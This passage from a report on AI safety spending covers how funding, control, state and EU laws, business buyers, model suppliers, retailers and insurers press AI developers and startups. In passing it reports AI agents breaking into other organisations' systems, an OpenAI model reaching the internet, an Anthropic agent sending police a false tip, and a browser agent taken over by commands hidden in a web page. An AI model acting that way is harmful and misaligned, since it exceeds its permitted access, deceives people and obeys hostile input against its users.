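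Anthropic's suppliers may put more pressure on it than its shareholders do. Mowshowitz estimates that it has committed to buy about $800 billion of computing power. It had $131 billion in cash before the listing, which raised nearly $118 billion before fees, so the commitments are more than three times its cash. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, and at that rate the commitments equal about 12 years of sales. Some of the contracts require minimum payments even if demand falls, and missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on others.

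These contracts work much like debt. Cohn and Wardlaw found that injuries rose after companies borrowed more, and the same mechanism could operate here, because a company with large fixed payments has a strong reason to keep selling, whoever holds the votes. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in that quarter, so it may meet the payments easily. If growth slowed, though, a long pause for safety would become much harder to afford, and Anthropic's share structure would not prevent that.

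### Stage, control and product

The table compares the four companies at the time of their most expensive known safety decision.

| Company | Money raised by then | Who had most control | Main users | Costly action | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | At least $150 million, plus the Google deal | Not disclosed | Consumers, including teenagers | Ended open-ended chats for under-18s, 2025 | Lawsuits and regulators' questions |
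| OpenAI | Well over $100 billion | A nonprofit foundation | Consumers and businesses | Paused training, 2026 | A model that reached the internet |
| xAI | About $40 billion | Elon Musk | Consumers on a social network | Restricted image editing, 2026 | Public outcry and government action |
| Anthropic | Tens of billions | Seven founders, with a trust choosing most directors | Mostly businesses | Refused the military's terms, 2026 | The military's demand, before any known harm |

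Funding stage explains these differences least well. xAI had well over 200 times as much money as Character.AI raised in its Series A, but reportedly had fewer safety specialists than a mature platform has in one small office. All four companies could easily have paid for more safety work, and as with Zoom and Facebook, the timing of their safety spending didn't depend on whether they had the money.

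Who controls the company matters more, but control doesn't predict whether the company will invest more or less in safety. Musk and Anthropic's founders both had enough power to ignore their investors. Musk gave up his company's public benefit status and ran a tiny safety team, while Anthropic's founders kept that status and turned away the Pentagon. Control lets leaders act on what they already believe, but it has limits, as OpenAI's board found when it dismissed Altman and Anthropic's founders found when they judged that they couldn't stop alone.

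The type of product seems to best explain what harm occurred and who demanded a response. Character.AI and OpenAI offered long, intimate conversations to users, including vulnerable teenagers, and families sued both companies. xAI attached an image generator to a social network, where the images spread publicly within minutes, and governments reacted within days. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses that use its models for programming, and its best-documented incidents involve computer intrusion. Business customers may also ask about security before signing a contract, unlike teenagers signing up for a companion app.

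However, product and funding are linked. Investors who valued Character.AI at $1 billion before it sold any subscriptions were betting on how much time people would spend with it, which favoured a product that was hard to stop using. So the investors may have had their greatest influence on safety when they chose what to fund, before anyone proposed a particular safeguard.

Four companies are too few to choose between three explanations, because almost any theory can be made to fit them. The founders' beliefs are also hard to separate from the other factors. People who worried about AI chose to start Anthropic, designed its trust and picked investors who would accept it. If a fund had forced the same trust on xAI, Musk might have ignored it. Like the social platforms, these companies are a poor sample of startups because they became famous, often for a failure.

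A fairer comparison would record each year the finances and safety staff of companies that sell the same product on different terms, such as the makers of the six companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested. It would also need companies with far less money, because even Character.AI, the smallest of these four, never had to choose between a safety specialist and two months of runway.

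## What AI developers of different sizes publish about safety

Researchers have also scored what AI developers publish about safety. These audits cover more companies than the four above, including some with far less money. They don't measure safety investment directly, but a company that reports outside tests of its model has usually spent staff time or money on them.

### The promise made in Seoul

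In May 2024, leading AI companies agreed to the voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, and others had joined by February 2025. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before a follow-up summit in France in early 2025, according to the law firm Freshfields. The framework had to state when a risk would become intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. The companies also promised to assign "sufficient resources" to internal accountability, without naming a sum.

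By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other six had published nothing of the kind: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), the French company Mistral and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute.

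Publishing a safety framework requires little of a company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all 12 frameworks and found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them. The median score was about 18%, and a company that adopted every other company's best practices would score 54%.

### Grades for nine companies

Seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, sorts 37 indicators into six areas, such as risk assessment, current harms and governance. Experts give each company a letter grade in the areas they know best and decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converts the grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and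 averages them.

Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Meta scored 1.32, and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, scored 0.88 and 0.87. The other three failed: xAI (0.65), the Chinese company DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33).

The leading companies also received poor grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the top four companies had all weakened earlier promises to pause development. None of the nine companies had run a controlled trial to measure how much its flagship model helps people cause harm.

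The method also disadvantages companies that don't claim to be building extremely powerful AI. Plans for controlling such systems make up four of the 37 indicators but a sixth of the final score, and six companies got an F for them. Quillon would too, although its customers have little reason to care.

### A hundred questions about openness

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving one point for each item a company discloses. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. Only ten of the indicators deal directly with a model's risks and the measures taken against them before release. Many of the others cover topics such as training data, energy use and who uses the product, so a high score indicates openness more than safety.

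IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's three years. Writer, with about 72, and AI21 Labs, with 66, came next. Both are much smaller than IBM and also sell to businesses. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba scored between 26 and 46. Mistral, xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney averaged 15.

The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues replaced more than half of the questions and made others stricter, which may explain some of the fall. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

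### Safety records for 30 agents

Most smaller AI developers build products on someone else's model, and only one of these audits covers many such products. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues examined 30 AI agents from 22 companies. Agents are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, such as booking travel or editing files. The researchers looked for 45 pieces of public information about each agent as of 31 December 2025. Eight concerned safety, including outside testing, known incidents and whether the agent runs in a sealed-off environment.

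No information was found for 135 of the 240 entries on AI agents' safety. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight of its entries, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had information on one each. Only four agents had their own formal safety documents, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft reported the most thoroughly.

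### Does the ranking follow money?

The table regroups the companies by size. It omits two organisations from Abu Dhabi that don't fit any group: G42, which published a framework, and the Technology Innovation Institute, which didn't.

| Group | AI Safety Index (maximum 4.3) | Transparency index (maximum 100) | Seoul signatories with a framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies with other businesses | Average 1.40: Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba | From 26 (Alibaba) to 95 (IBM) | 6 of 8 |
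| AI companies that have raised tens of billions of dollars | Average 1.86: Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | From 14 (xAI) to 46 (Anthropic) | 3 of 3 |
| Smaller developers | Average 0.56: Z.ai, DeepSeek, Mistral | From 14 (Midjourney) to about 72 (Writer) | 2 of 7 |

Richer companies do better in the AI Safety Index and are more likely to have published a framework. But location could explain part of the gap in frameworks, because three of the five smaller signatories without one are Chinese and answer to a different regulatory system. Two of the other four smaller signatories had published a framework: Magic, an American startup that develops coding models, and Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses.

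A developer's wealth predicts little about its score in the transparency index, where smaller developers' scores vary almost as widely as those of large ones. Changes in ranking since 2023 don't follow wealth either. Of the six companies scored in every edition, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second to last in 2025, although both had grown much richer. AI21 Labs and Anthropic rose to the top two places over the same period, and Anthropic was also raising billions. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it.

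xAI is the clearest case of a rich company with low scores. It failed the AI Safety Index and tied for last on transparency. It has published a framework, but one of the experts called its risk thresholds "effectively non-binding" because nobody has clear authority to act on them.

AI startups can score low on transparency without pressure from venture investors. Midjourney, which tied with xAI, grew without outside investors, and a Chinese hedge fund set up and financed DeepSeek. However, two companies are too few to show how much venture funding affects openness about safety.

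A company's customers may affect what it publishes about safety more than its size does. The top three companies in the transparency index all sell mainly to businesses, which often ask where a model's data came from before they buy. But business customers don't seem to ask for every kind of safety information. Staufer and colleagues found no information for 66% of the safety entries for business workflow agents, compared with 44% for chat agents. The makers of the business agents include Microsoft, SAP and Salesforce, which can easily afford to write a report. They tend to publish security certificates instead of tests of how the agent behaves.

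### What the audits miss

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company has poor safety practices or has good ones but says little about them. It can't independently check companies' claims, and it doesn't score their spending on protecting models from theft because they rarely disclose it.

Disclosure also takes staff time. Wan and colleagues gave companies four weeks to prepare a report on the 100 indicators. If one Quillon employee costing $20,000 a month worked on the report full-time for four weeks, it would cost about $18,500, or 8% of a month's budget after a median seed round. Quillon could afford that once, but several audits a year would be a burden. Large companies can hire people for this work, and new laws require some of them to publish safety documents anyway.

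Companies that prepared their own reports scored much higher. AI21 Labs gained 19 points after responding to its first scores. For the six companies that didn't submit a report, the researchers searched for the information themselves and with an AI agent. On average, the agent found additional information on 13 of the 100 indicators. A small company that publishes useful information in an obscure place and has nobody to point it out could easily lose points.

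A company that builds on another developer's model may also have safeguards it doesn't describe. Except for those from the largest developers and the Chinese companies, most of the agents rely on OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Google's models, which have some built-in safeguards. HubSpot, which makes sales and marketing software, runs its agents on OpenAI's models. It adds a protective filter and has paid an outside firm to try to break in, but it hasn't published the results.

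These borrowed safeguards are limited, because giving a model tools, memory and access to websites creates new dangers. Staufer and colleagues found no safety tests of Comet, the browser agent from the startup Perplexity, as a complete product. In 2025, security researchers showed that a malicious web page could secretly give it commands. Users couldn't have learned of this weakness from a safety report on the underlying model.

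Tests of how models behave can also rank developers differently from audits of their documents. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker that compares how models behave as autonomous agents. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did worst. Yet companies that release such models were more open on average than those that don't, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). A developer can therefore be open about a model that behaves badly, though the comparison is rough because the two projects didn't study the same set of models.

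None of these audits covers companies as small as Quillon. The AI Agent Index included only agents that had a large public following or whose developer was either prominent in AI or worth at least $1 billion. Even Mistral, one of the smaller developers in the table, was valued at €11.7 billion in 2025, well over ten times the median Series D valuation in Walker's figures. Staufer and colleagues warn that smaller agents may follow different patterns. The results are therefore better evidence about differences among well-funded companies than about changes between a seed round and a Series B.

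### How smaller developers answer

One company that declined to take part in the transparency index said its team was too busy to prepare a report, and another said this kind of openness didn't suit a company that sells to businesses. Wan and colleagues don't say which companies gave these reasons. Those that declined include Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia as well as Cohere and 01.AI, so the company that was too busy wasn't necessarily a small one. The claim about business customers is hard to accept because IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs sell to businesses and took the top three places in the index.

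METR has written an example framework for developers whose models are less capable than the leading ones. It would make a company's first framework cheaper to draft, but the company would still have to pay for the tests it promised to run.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told CNBC on 29 September 2026 that the American debate over AI safety "has been a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". The day before, OpenAI had cancelled the release of a model that failed to meet its safety standards. Mensch said companies need systems that can contain AI agents, and Mistral gives its business customers tools to monitor theirs. Constantin (2026), in *'A cover for the negligence'*, adds that Mistral has no plans to slow the development of its advanced models.

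Mensch has a point about the leading companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have the best grades in the AI Safety Index, but their detailed safety frameworks didn't prevent both companies' agents from breaking into other organisations' systems in 2026. However, several of these cases are public because the companies disclosed them, and outsiders can't tell whether Mistral has had fewer incidents or has reported fewer.

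His argument also doesn't explain all of Mistral's low grades. Mistral got an F for current harms, a grade based partly on tests of how models behave, and the Future of Life Institute says Mistral's models did much worse on these tests than most competitors' models. Mistral has cooperated with regulators more than some richer companies have. It signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Meta refused to sign.

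Lack of money probably doesn't explain Mistral's missing framework, because Magic published one with far less. Mensch said Mistral had been raising capital to train "bigger and more powerful models", and he expects its next generation to narrow the American companies' lead considerably. Mistral is trying to catch up, and people in that position made more unsafe choices in the simplified race experiment. A large funding round could increase such a developer's need for safety work faster than it increases the amount done.

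## Laws, customers, suppliers and insurers that press small developers

Startups sometimes have to do safety work before they can comfortably afford it. A school district may refuse to buy a chatbot without a security review, and a shop may stop selling a toy that gives children dangerous advice. New laws on advanced AI require almost nothing of small companies, though they have attracted more attention than these commercial pressures.

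### What a startup with $20 million in revenue escapes

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on "frontier developers", companies that train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A *large* frontier developer also had revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, above $500 million in the previous year. The three states' definitions are "materially identical", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The European Union's AI Act applies stricter duties from a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations (DLA Piper, 2025), whatever the developer's revenue.

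| Law | In force | Basic duties start at | Heavier duties start at | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | 15 days | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations | Same as California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations, for large developers only |
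| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | 10²⁶ operations | Same as California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act (rules for general-purpose models) | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | About 10²³ operations, under official guidelines | 10²⁵ operations | Without undue delay, above 10²⁵ operations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

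The California details come from AGORA's copy of the act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the New York details come from the bill published by the New York State Senate. The information on the Illinois fines comes from a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments.

If Quillon grew to $20 million in yearly revenue, or about 111,000 families paying $15 a month, it would still have no duties under the three state laws. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers, so Quillon would have no duties under these laws even with $600 million in revenue.

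A second startup also earns $20 million but has trained its own model above the threshold. Before releasing the model, it must publish a short report that includes the release date, intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents, such as losing control of a model that then injures someone. It is exempt from the more expensive duties of publishing a safety framework and summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, registering in New York and helping pay for the regulator, and hiring an independent auditor every year in Illinois. If it failed to publish the short report, neither California nor New York could fine it under these acts, because their fines apply only to large developers.

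Few startups could afford to reach the state threshold of 10²⁶ operations. An NVIDIA H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so a training run of that size would take about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, it would cost about $140 million, more than twice the median Series D round. The EU's threshold for heavier duties is a tenth as high, so reaching it would cost about $14 million, or roughly the median Series A round. A startup that spent all of that round on one training run would have to assess and reduce large-scale risks from its model, even if it had no revenue.

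More companies will cross these thresholds as chips improve. Only a handful of models now exceed 10²⁶ operations, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). California's legislators deliberately left out smaller companies, an approach that a California Assembly committee analysis called "very light-touch". But the act also states that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

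Laws about particular products affect startups much sooner. American privacy law requires Quillon to get a parent's consent before it collects personal data from a child under 13, even if Quillon has only one customer. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide, and users harmed by a violation can sue. In the EU, an AI system that evaluates what pupils have learned can count as high-risk. From December 2027, developers of high-risk systems like these will have to manage risks and keep records.

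Some states have gone further and banned products. California will ban the manufacture and sale of certain companion-chatbot toys for children under 16 for four years from January 2027. New York will ban certain chatbot toys for children 12 and under for five years from February (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*). These bans will keep unsafe toys away from children, but they also reduce the reward for making a safer toy, because its maker can't sell it in those states either.

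The frontier laws are too new to judge by results. On the day the Illinois House passed its bill, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to match all three states' rules, so the largest developers do respond to legislation. For startups, the best evidence is still the survey in which those with experience of European privacy law were more likely to have AI principles, although having principles doesn't mean they spend money on safety.

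### The $344,000 compliance bill

Opponents of these laws argue that compliance costs protect large companies from competition. A rule that costs every company $300,000 takes 1.5% of the revenue of a company earning $20 million but only 0.0015% for one earning $20 billion. Richardson and Tanenblatt (2026), in *America’s AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China*, cite the self-driving startup PerceptIn. They say the company, which later closed, budgeted $10,000 to comply with American AI rules but paid more than $344,000 per project.

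*Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization May Be Holding Start-Ups Back*, published in Kennedy School Review, draws on first-hand experience at PerceptIn. The costs it describes came from projects in China, Europe and Japan, not from American rules. One European city asked for a plan covering 40 risky situations. PerceptIn had budgeted $10,000 and 20 days of staff time, but the plan took 400 days and cost $200,000. In China, the company spent $300,000 a year on testing because there were no detailed standards to follow. The $500,000 it spent in Japan included a marketing campaign to win the government's confidence.

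Some of that money would count as safety investment under almost any definition. A company that puts driverless vehicles on public roads should test them in realistic situations whether or not a regulator asks. Quillon, a chatbot company, has no vehicles to test, so $344,000 is a poor estimate of what it would pay.

*Kennedy School Review* also simulated a startup whose fixed compliance costs triple, turning a 13% profit margin into a 7% loss. This 20-point drop implies that the costs start at 10% of revenue. For Quillon, with $20 million in revenue, they would have to rise from $2 million to $6 million a year. The simulation shows how sensitive a startup could be to large compliance costs, but it doesn't show that startups actually face costs of that size.

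Richardson and Tanenblatt give a lower figure for an American rule, estimating that California's privacy and cybersecurity requirements cost a small business nearly $16,000 a year. That would be about 0.6% of Quillon's yearly spending after a median seed round, and 2.4% for a startup with $655,000 a year to spend, the seed-stage average Jung and Lindfors gave around 2023 in *Startups and AI policy*. Either startup could afford one such rule, but the burden would grow if every state required different paperwork. States passed at least 145 AI-related laws in 2025, though no single company has to follow them all.

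The three frontier laws exempt most small companies, which seems to answer the objection. But Jung and Lindfors, who write for the startup advocacy group Engine, think lawmakers use size thresholds as an excuse for burdensome rules, which then apply to a growing company earlier in its life than they applied to today's largest companies. That is a weak objection to a threshold of $500 million in revenue, because a company of that size could cover $1 million in compliance costs with 0.2% of its revenue.

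The argument is stronger against product laws that exempt nobody. Richardson and Tanenblatt give the example of a three-person team building a tool to screen job applicants. In many places, that team has the same basic duties as a company with a thousand employees. But a biased tool does the same harm to the applicants it rejects, whatever the size of the team that made it. Jung and Lindfors suggest making compliance cheaper by shortening official guidance, such as a federal guide to AI risk that is nearly 50 pages long and has a playbook of over 200 pages. They also favour legal protection for companies that follow recognised good practice, which would give startups a reason to follow it before anyone sues them.

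### Buyers who send a questionnaire

A large customer can require safety work from a startup of any size. Before a school district buys Quillon's chatbot, it may ask who can read pupils' conversations, how quickly Quillon deletes them and whether the company supplying the language model may train on them. It may also ask for an independent auditor's report on Quillon's security. The contract can require Quillon to report data breaches promptly, allow inspections and pay for certain losses. Many American districts use a standard privacy agreement, so one set of safeguards can satisfy many customers.

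This pressure can begin with a startup's first big sale, possibly before its Series A. Suppose a district offers Quillon $100,000 a year if it first spends $40,000 on security work and an audit. (Both figures are invented.) The work would use about five days of the company's seed-stage runway, and the contract would recover that cost within five months. An investor would probably approve, because the contract would also improve the revenue figures Quillon needs for its next round.

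Parents who subscribe at home have no such influence. They accept Quillon's terms, and at $15 a month none of them has the leverage to demand an audit. Two startups with the same chatbot and investors could therefore spend very different amounts on safety if one sold to schools and the other to families.

Frontier laws may reach small companies indirectly through these contracts. In *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, written before the act took effect, two lawyers predicted that it would not cover most businesses, but that those businesses might notice its effects when customers check their suppliers (Peltz and Lawrence, 2025). Makers of business agents publish security certificates, which are better evidence that buyers care about security.

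Founders also seem to think of safety mainly as security. Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger*, spoke to several during a week of public alarm about AI in September, and their concern was cybersecurity. Some had found that AI makes security work cheaper. Modal, which provides computing infrastructure for AI, uses advanced models to do some of the work of expensive outside consultants. Jean-Denis Greze, co-founder of the assistant startup Town, said continuous security monitoring used to cost too much but is now worth it.

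Cheaper monitoring helps a startup with a short runway satisfy a demanding customer. But a secure chatbot can still give a child terrible advice, and a buyer who asks only about security may never find out. A school district is more likely to ask about the advice because it answers to parents, while a company buying a sales assistant has less reason to care how the assistant treats people outside the company.

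### Rules that come with a rented model

Quillon must also follow the rules of the company whose model it rents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all prohibit certain uses, and some of their rules deal with children. Anthropic requires organisations that offer its models to minors to add safeguards such as age checks, content filters and monitoring. Google has barred developers from using its Gemini API in services aimed at under-18s. These rules apply from a startup's first day, however little money it has raised.

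Suppliers can enforce safety rules quickly. In November 2025, the American consumer group PIRG reported that Kumma, a teddy bear made by the startup FoloToy and running on an OpenAI model, had discussed sexual fetishes and explained how to light matches. OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access, and FoloToy stopped selling the bear while it carried out a safety review, whereas a lawsuit would have taken years. But the bear was already on sale when outsiders found the problem, and FoloToy began selling it again within weeks.

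The survey result on startups that got data from technology companies fits this, but a supplier that wants to avoid scandals involving its model also earns money from every conversation. It sees only what passes through its own systems, so it may not know that a startup's app keeps sending children notifications at midnight.

A startup can avoid this supervision by switching to a downloadable model. No outside company then watches its traffic for abuse or can suspend its account. The model may still refuse some dangerous requests, but further training can weaken those refusals, sometimes by accident. The licence may prohibit harmful uses, but the model's developer will rarely know if a startup breaks it. Free filters exist, but the startup has to install them, test them on its own users and deal with the content they flag.

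Suppose, again with invented figures, that Quillon pays $60,000 a month to rent a model and could run a downloadable one for $25,000. Switching would save $35,000 a month. If Quillon spends $20,000 of that on an engineer to replace the supplier's safeguards, it still saves $15,000 and may protect children better than the general-purpose supplier did. But if it is running out of cash, it will be tempted to keep the whole $35,000.

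### Amazon and the talking toys

App stores and shops can stop a product from reaching customers. Google Play requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive material without leaving the app. Apple requires apps to get permission before they share personal data with another company's AI. These rules apply to companies of every size, but the stores may find them easier to enforce against a small startup than a large company. During the Grok scandal of January 2026, three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their stores, but neither company did.

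By 2 December 2026, Amazon was removing AI toys made by brands it hadn't approved. In PIRG's tests the month before, a plush bunny sold on Amazon told a tester where to find bleach at home and discussed sexual topics. NBC News easily got a plush cat to describe gang rape and executions, according to *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026). On 23 November, more than 150 organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling such toys.

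Amazon says brands selling AI toys "must be pre-approved and meet additional safety and privacy requirements," in a statement quoted by Giella. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon removes AI toys from unapproved brands after safety tests* that Amazon told Mashable toys must suit children, follow privacy laws and get parental consent where required, and that parents must be able to control their child's activity and data. Neither statement sets a minimum company size.

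Being removed from Amazon could hurt a small toy company more than a fine. Amazon removed AI toys about two weeks after PIRG's report, soon enough to affect a startup's next funding round. It did so just before Christmas, giving up some sales of its own. But PIRG had found similar problems a year earlier, and Amazon acted only after new tests and a public campaign. Some AI toys remained on sale, according to the child advocacy group Fairplay, and eBay had not followed. Walmart says it blocks children's AI toys that don't meet its certification requirements.

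Toys from Miko were among those Amazon removed, although PIRG had reported improvements in the Miko 3, a robot for children aged five to ten. It protested less than before when testers ended a conversation, and parents could turn the chatbot off completely. Miko says PIRG also named it the platform with the most consistent safeguards. Toy companies will have a strong reason to invest in safety if Amazon approves toys like this one and keeps rejecting worse ones, but much less reason if approval depends on paperwork or how well known a brand is. Fairplay has asked Amazon to make its approval process public.

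Retailers' safety rules can favour large companies, as laws can. Amazon staff told sellers on the Amazon Seller Forums that all children's toys would need annual testing, and one seller worried about small businesses that make toys by hand. In the EU and Britain, Amazon has required independent verification of toys since September 2025, according to its European seller forums. Ordinary toy tests cover hazards such as small parts and toxic materials, so a company could pay for them without learning that its AI toy bunny talks about bleach.

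### Who pays when the company can't

Since 2 November 2026, Amazon has also required everyone selling children's products in its American store to carry $1 million of liability insurance, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon forces $1M cover on small safety-category sellers from November 2*. Previously, the requirement normally applied only to sellers whose sales had exceeded $10,000 in a month. The policy must cover bodily injury, and its deductible can't exceed $10,000 per claim.

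Insurance can make a poor company behave more like a rich one if the insurer charges careful companies less. Suppose a hypothetical company can halve its yearly chance of a $1 million claim from 2% to 1%. The insurer's expected yearly cost falls from $20,000 to $10,000, so the company could save up to $10,000 a year on its premium. That might pay for a better filter, but not for a $100,000 audit. To justify the audit, the company would need much more cover, because an insurer that will pay at most $1 million has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond that amount.

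Caskey and Ozel's study of workplace injuries supports the idea that insurers can press companies to invest in safety. Pressure to meet earnings forecasts increased injuries less in states where injuries raised insurance costs more. However, workplace injury insurers had long records of claims, while insurers of AI products have very few, and some are avoiding the risk altogether. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurance policies, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. A toy company whose policy included one might be covered if a child choked on a button, but not if the toy's chatbot had told the child to swallow it.

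Other insurers see a business opportunity. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a venture-backed startup, has written a standard for AI agents and links insurance to an audit against that standard. This could suit a small developer whose customers ask for both proof of safety and insurance. But an insurer that audits too strictly loses customers to its rivals, and it will take years of claims data to tell whether the audited companies cause less harm.

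By October 2026, strict liability was gaining support as a way to make AI companies more careful (Kahn, 2026, *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*). Anthropic had just revealed that one of its agents had tried to fill in visa applications and sent police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Under strict liability, nobody would need to prove that a company had been careless, which is hard when even its own engineers can't fully explain what a model did. Many places already apply this rule to the owners of dangerous animals such as tigers, who must pay for the harm their animals cause even if they were careful.

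Strict liability does little to deter a company that can't pay the damages, and it can deter such a company even less than ordinary negligence would. In the earlier example, a chatbot company with $75 million would pay for the $1 million test under negligence but not under strict liability.

Kahn notes that Character.AI has since filed for bankruptcy. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company, and people with injury claims are usually paid after lenders whose loans are secured on its assets. Google could still pay its part of any settlement with the families, but most startups have no such partner.

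Governments could require startups to carry insurance, as most American states do for drivers. That would work only if insurers covered harm from AI, and the exclusions suggest that many don't want to. Governments could also make the company that supplies the model liable alongside the startup. The supplier could afford to pay and would have a strong reason to check what startups build. But it might also decide that Quillon's homework chatbot for children isn't worth the risk and stop supplying the model.

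Kahn warns that strict liability might push AI companies into their customers' markets. OpenAI or Google could decide that if they must pay for the mistakes of a customer's homework chatbot, they may as well sell the chatbot themselves. Kahn also warns that strict liability could hold back open-source AI, presumably because a developer can't supervise people who have downloaded its model. Children might be safer if fewer, richer companies made their chatbots, but much of that improvement would come from small developers leaving the market.

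### What investors have promised

In November 2023, the nonprofit Responsible Innovation Labs published voluntary commitments that resulted from some venture firms' work with the US Commerce Department on responsible-AI guidelines. More than 30 firms, including General Catalyst, supported the commitments. Startups that adopt them promise to put someone in charge of responsible AI, explain their products openly, forecast risks, test for them and keep improving. The investors promise to make reasonable efforts to encourage these practices and to consider them when choosing investments.

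These promises can apply from the seed round onwards, but they are easy to make and set no minimum for what a startup must spend on safety. They could still help a founder who wants to do safety work, because she can remind a director that his firm signed up to them.

In 2023, Amnesty International USA and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reviewed 12 large investors in generative AI, ten of them venture firms and two startup accelerators. Three had publicly committed to considering responsible technology when they invest, and only one said it checked for human rights problems beforehand. Others may have asked founders about these problems without saying so publicly, but a founder preparing to raise money would have had little reason to expect the question.

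To be binding, a promise about safety would have to appear in the investment contract. The American venture industry's model agreements include an optional cybersecurity clause that commits a startup to restrict access to confidential and personal data within a few months of the investment. No widely used model term sheet makes funding conditional on the product being safe for its users.

A venture deal can make part of the funding conditional on safety testing. Investors sometimes pay for a round in parts, with the later payments due when the company reaches a milestone. A fund investing $14.4 million in Quillon's Series A could hold back $1 million until independent testers had tried the chatbot with children. The founders would then have a reason to finish the tests quickly, because going without the $1 million would shorten Quillon's runway by more than a month. But a founder with several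 offers could choose a fund that didn't require the tests.
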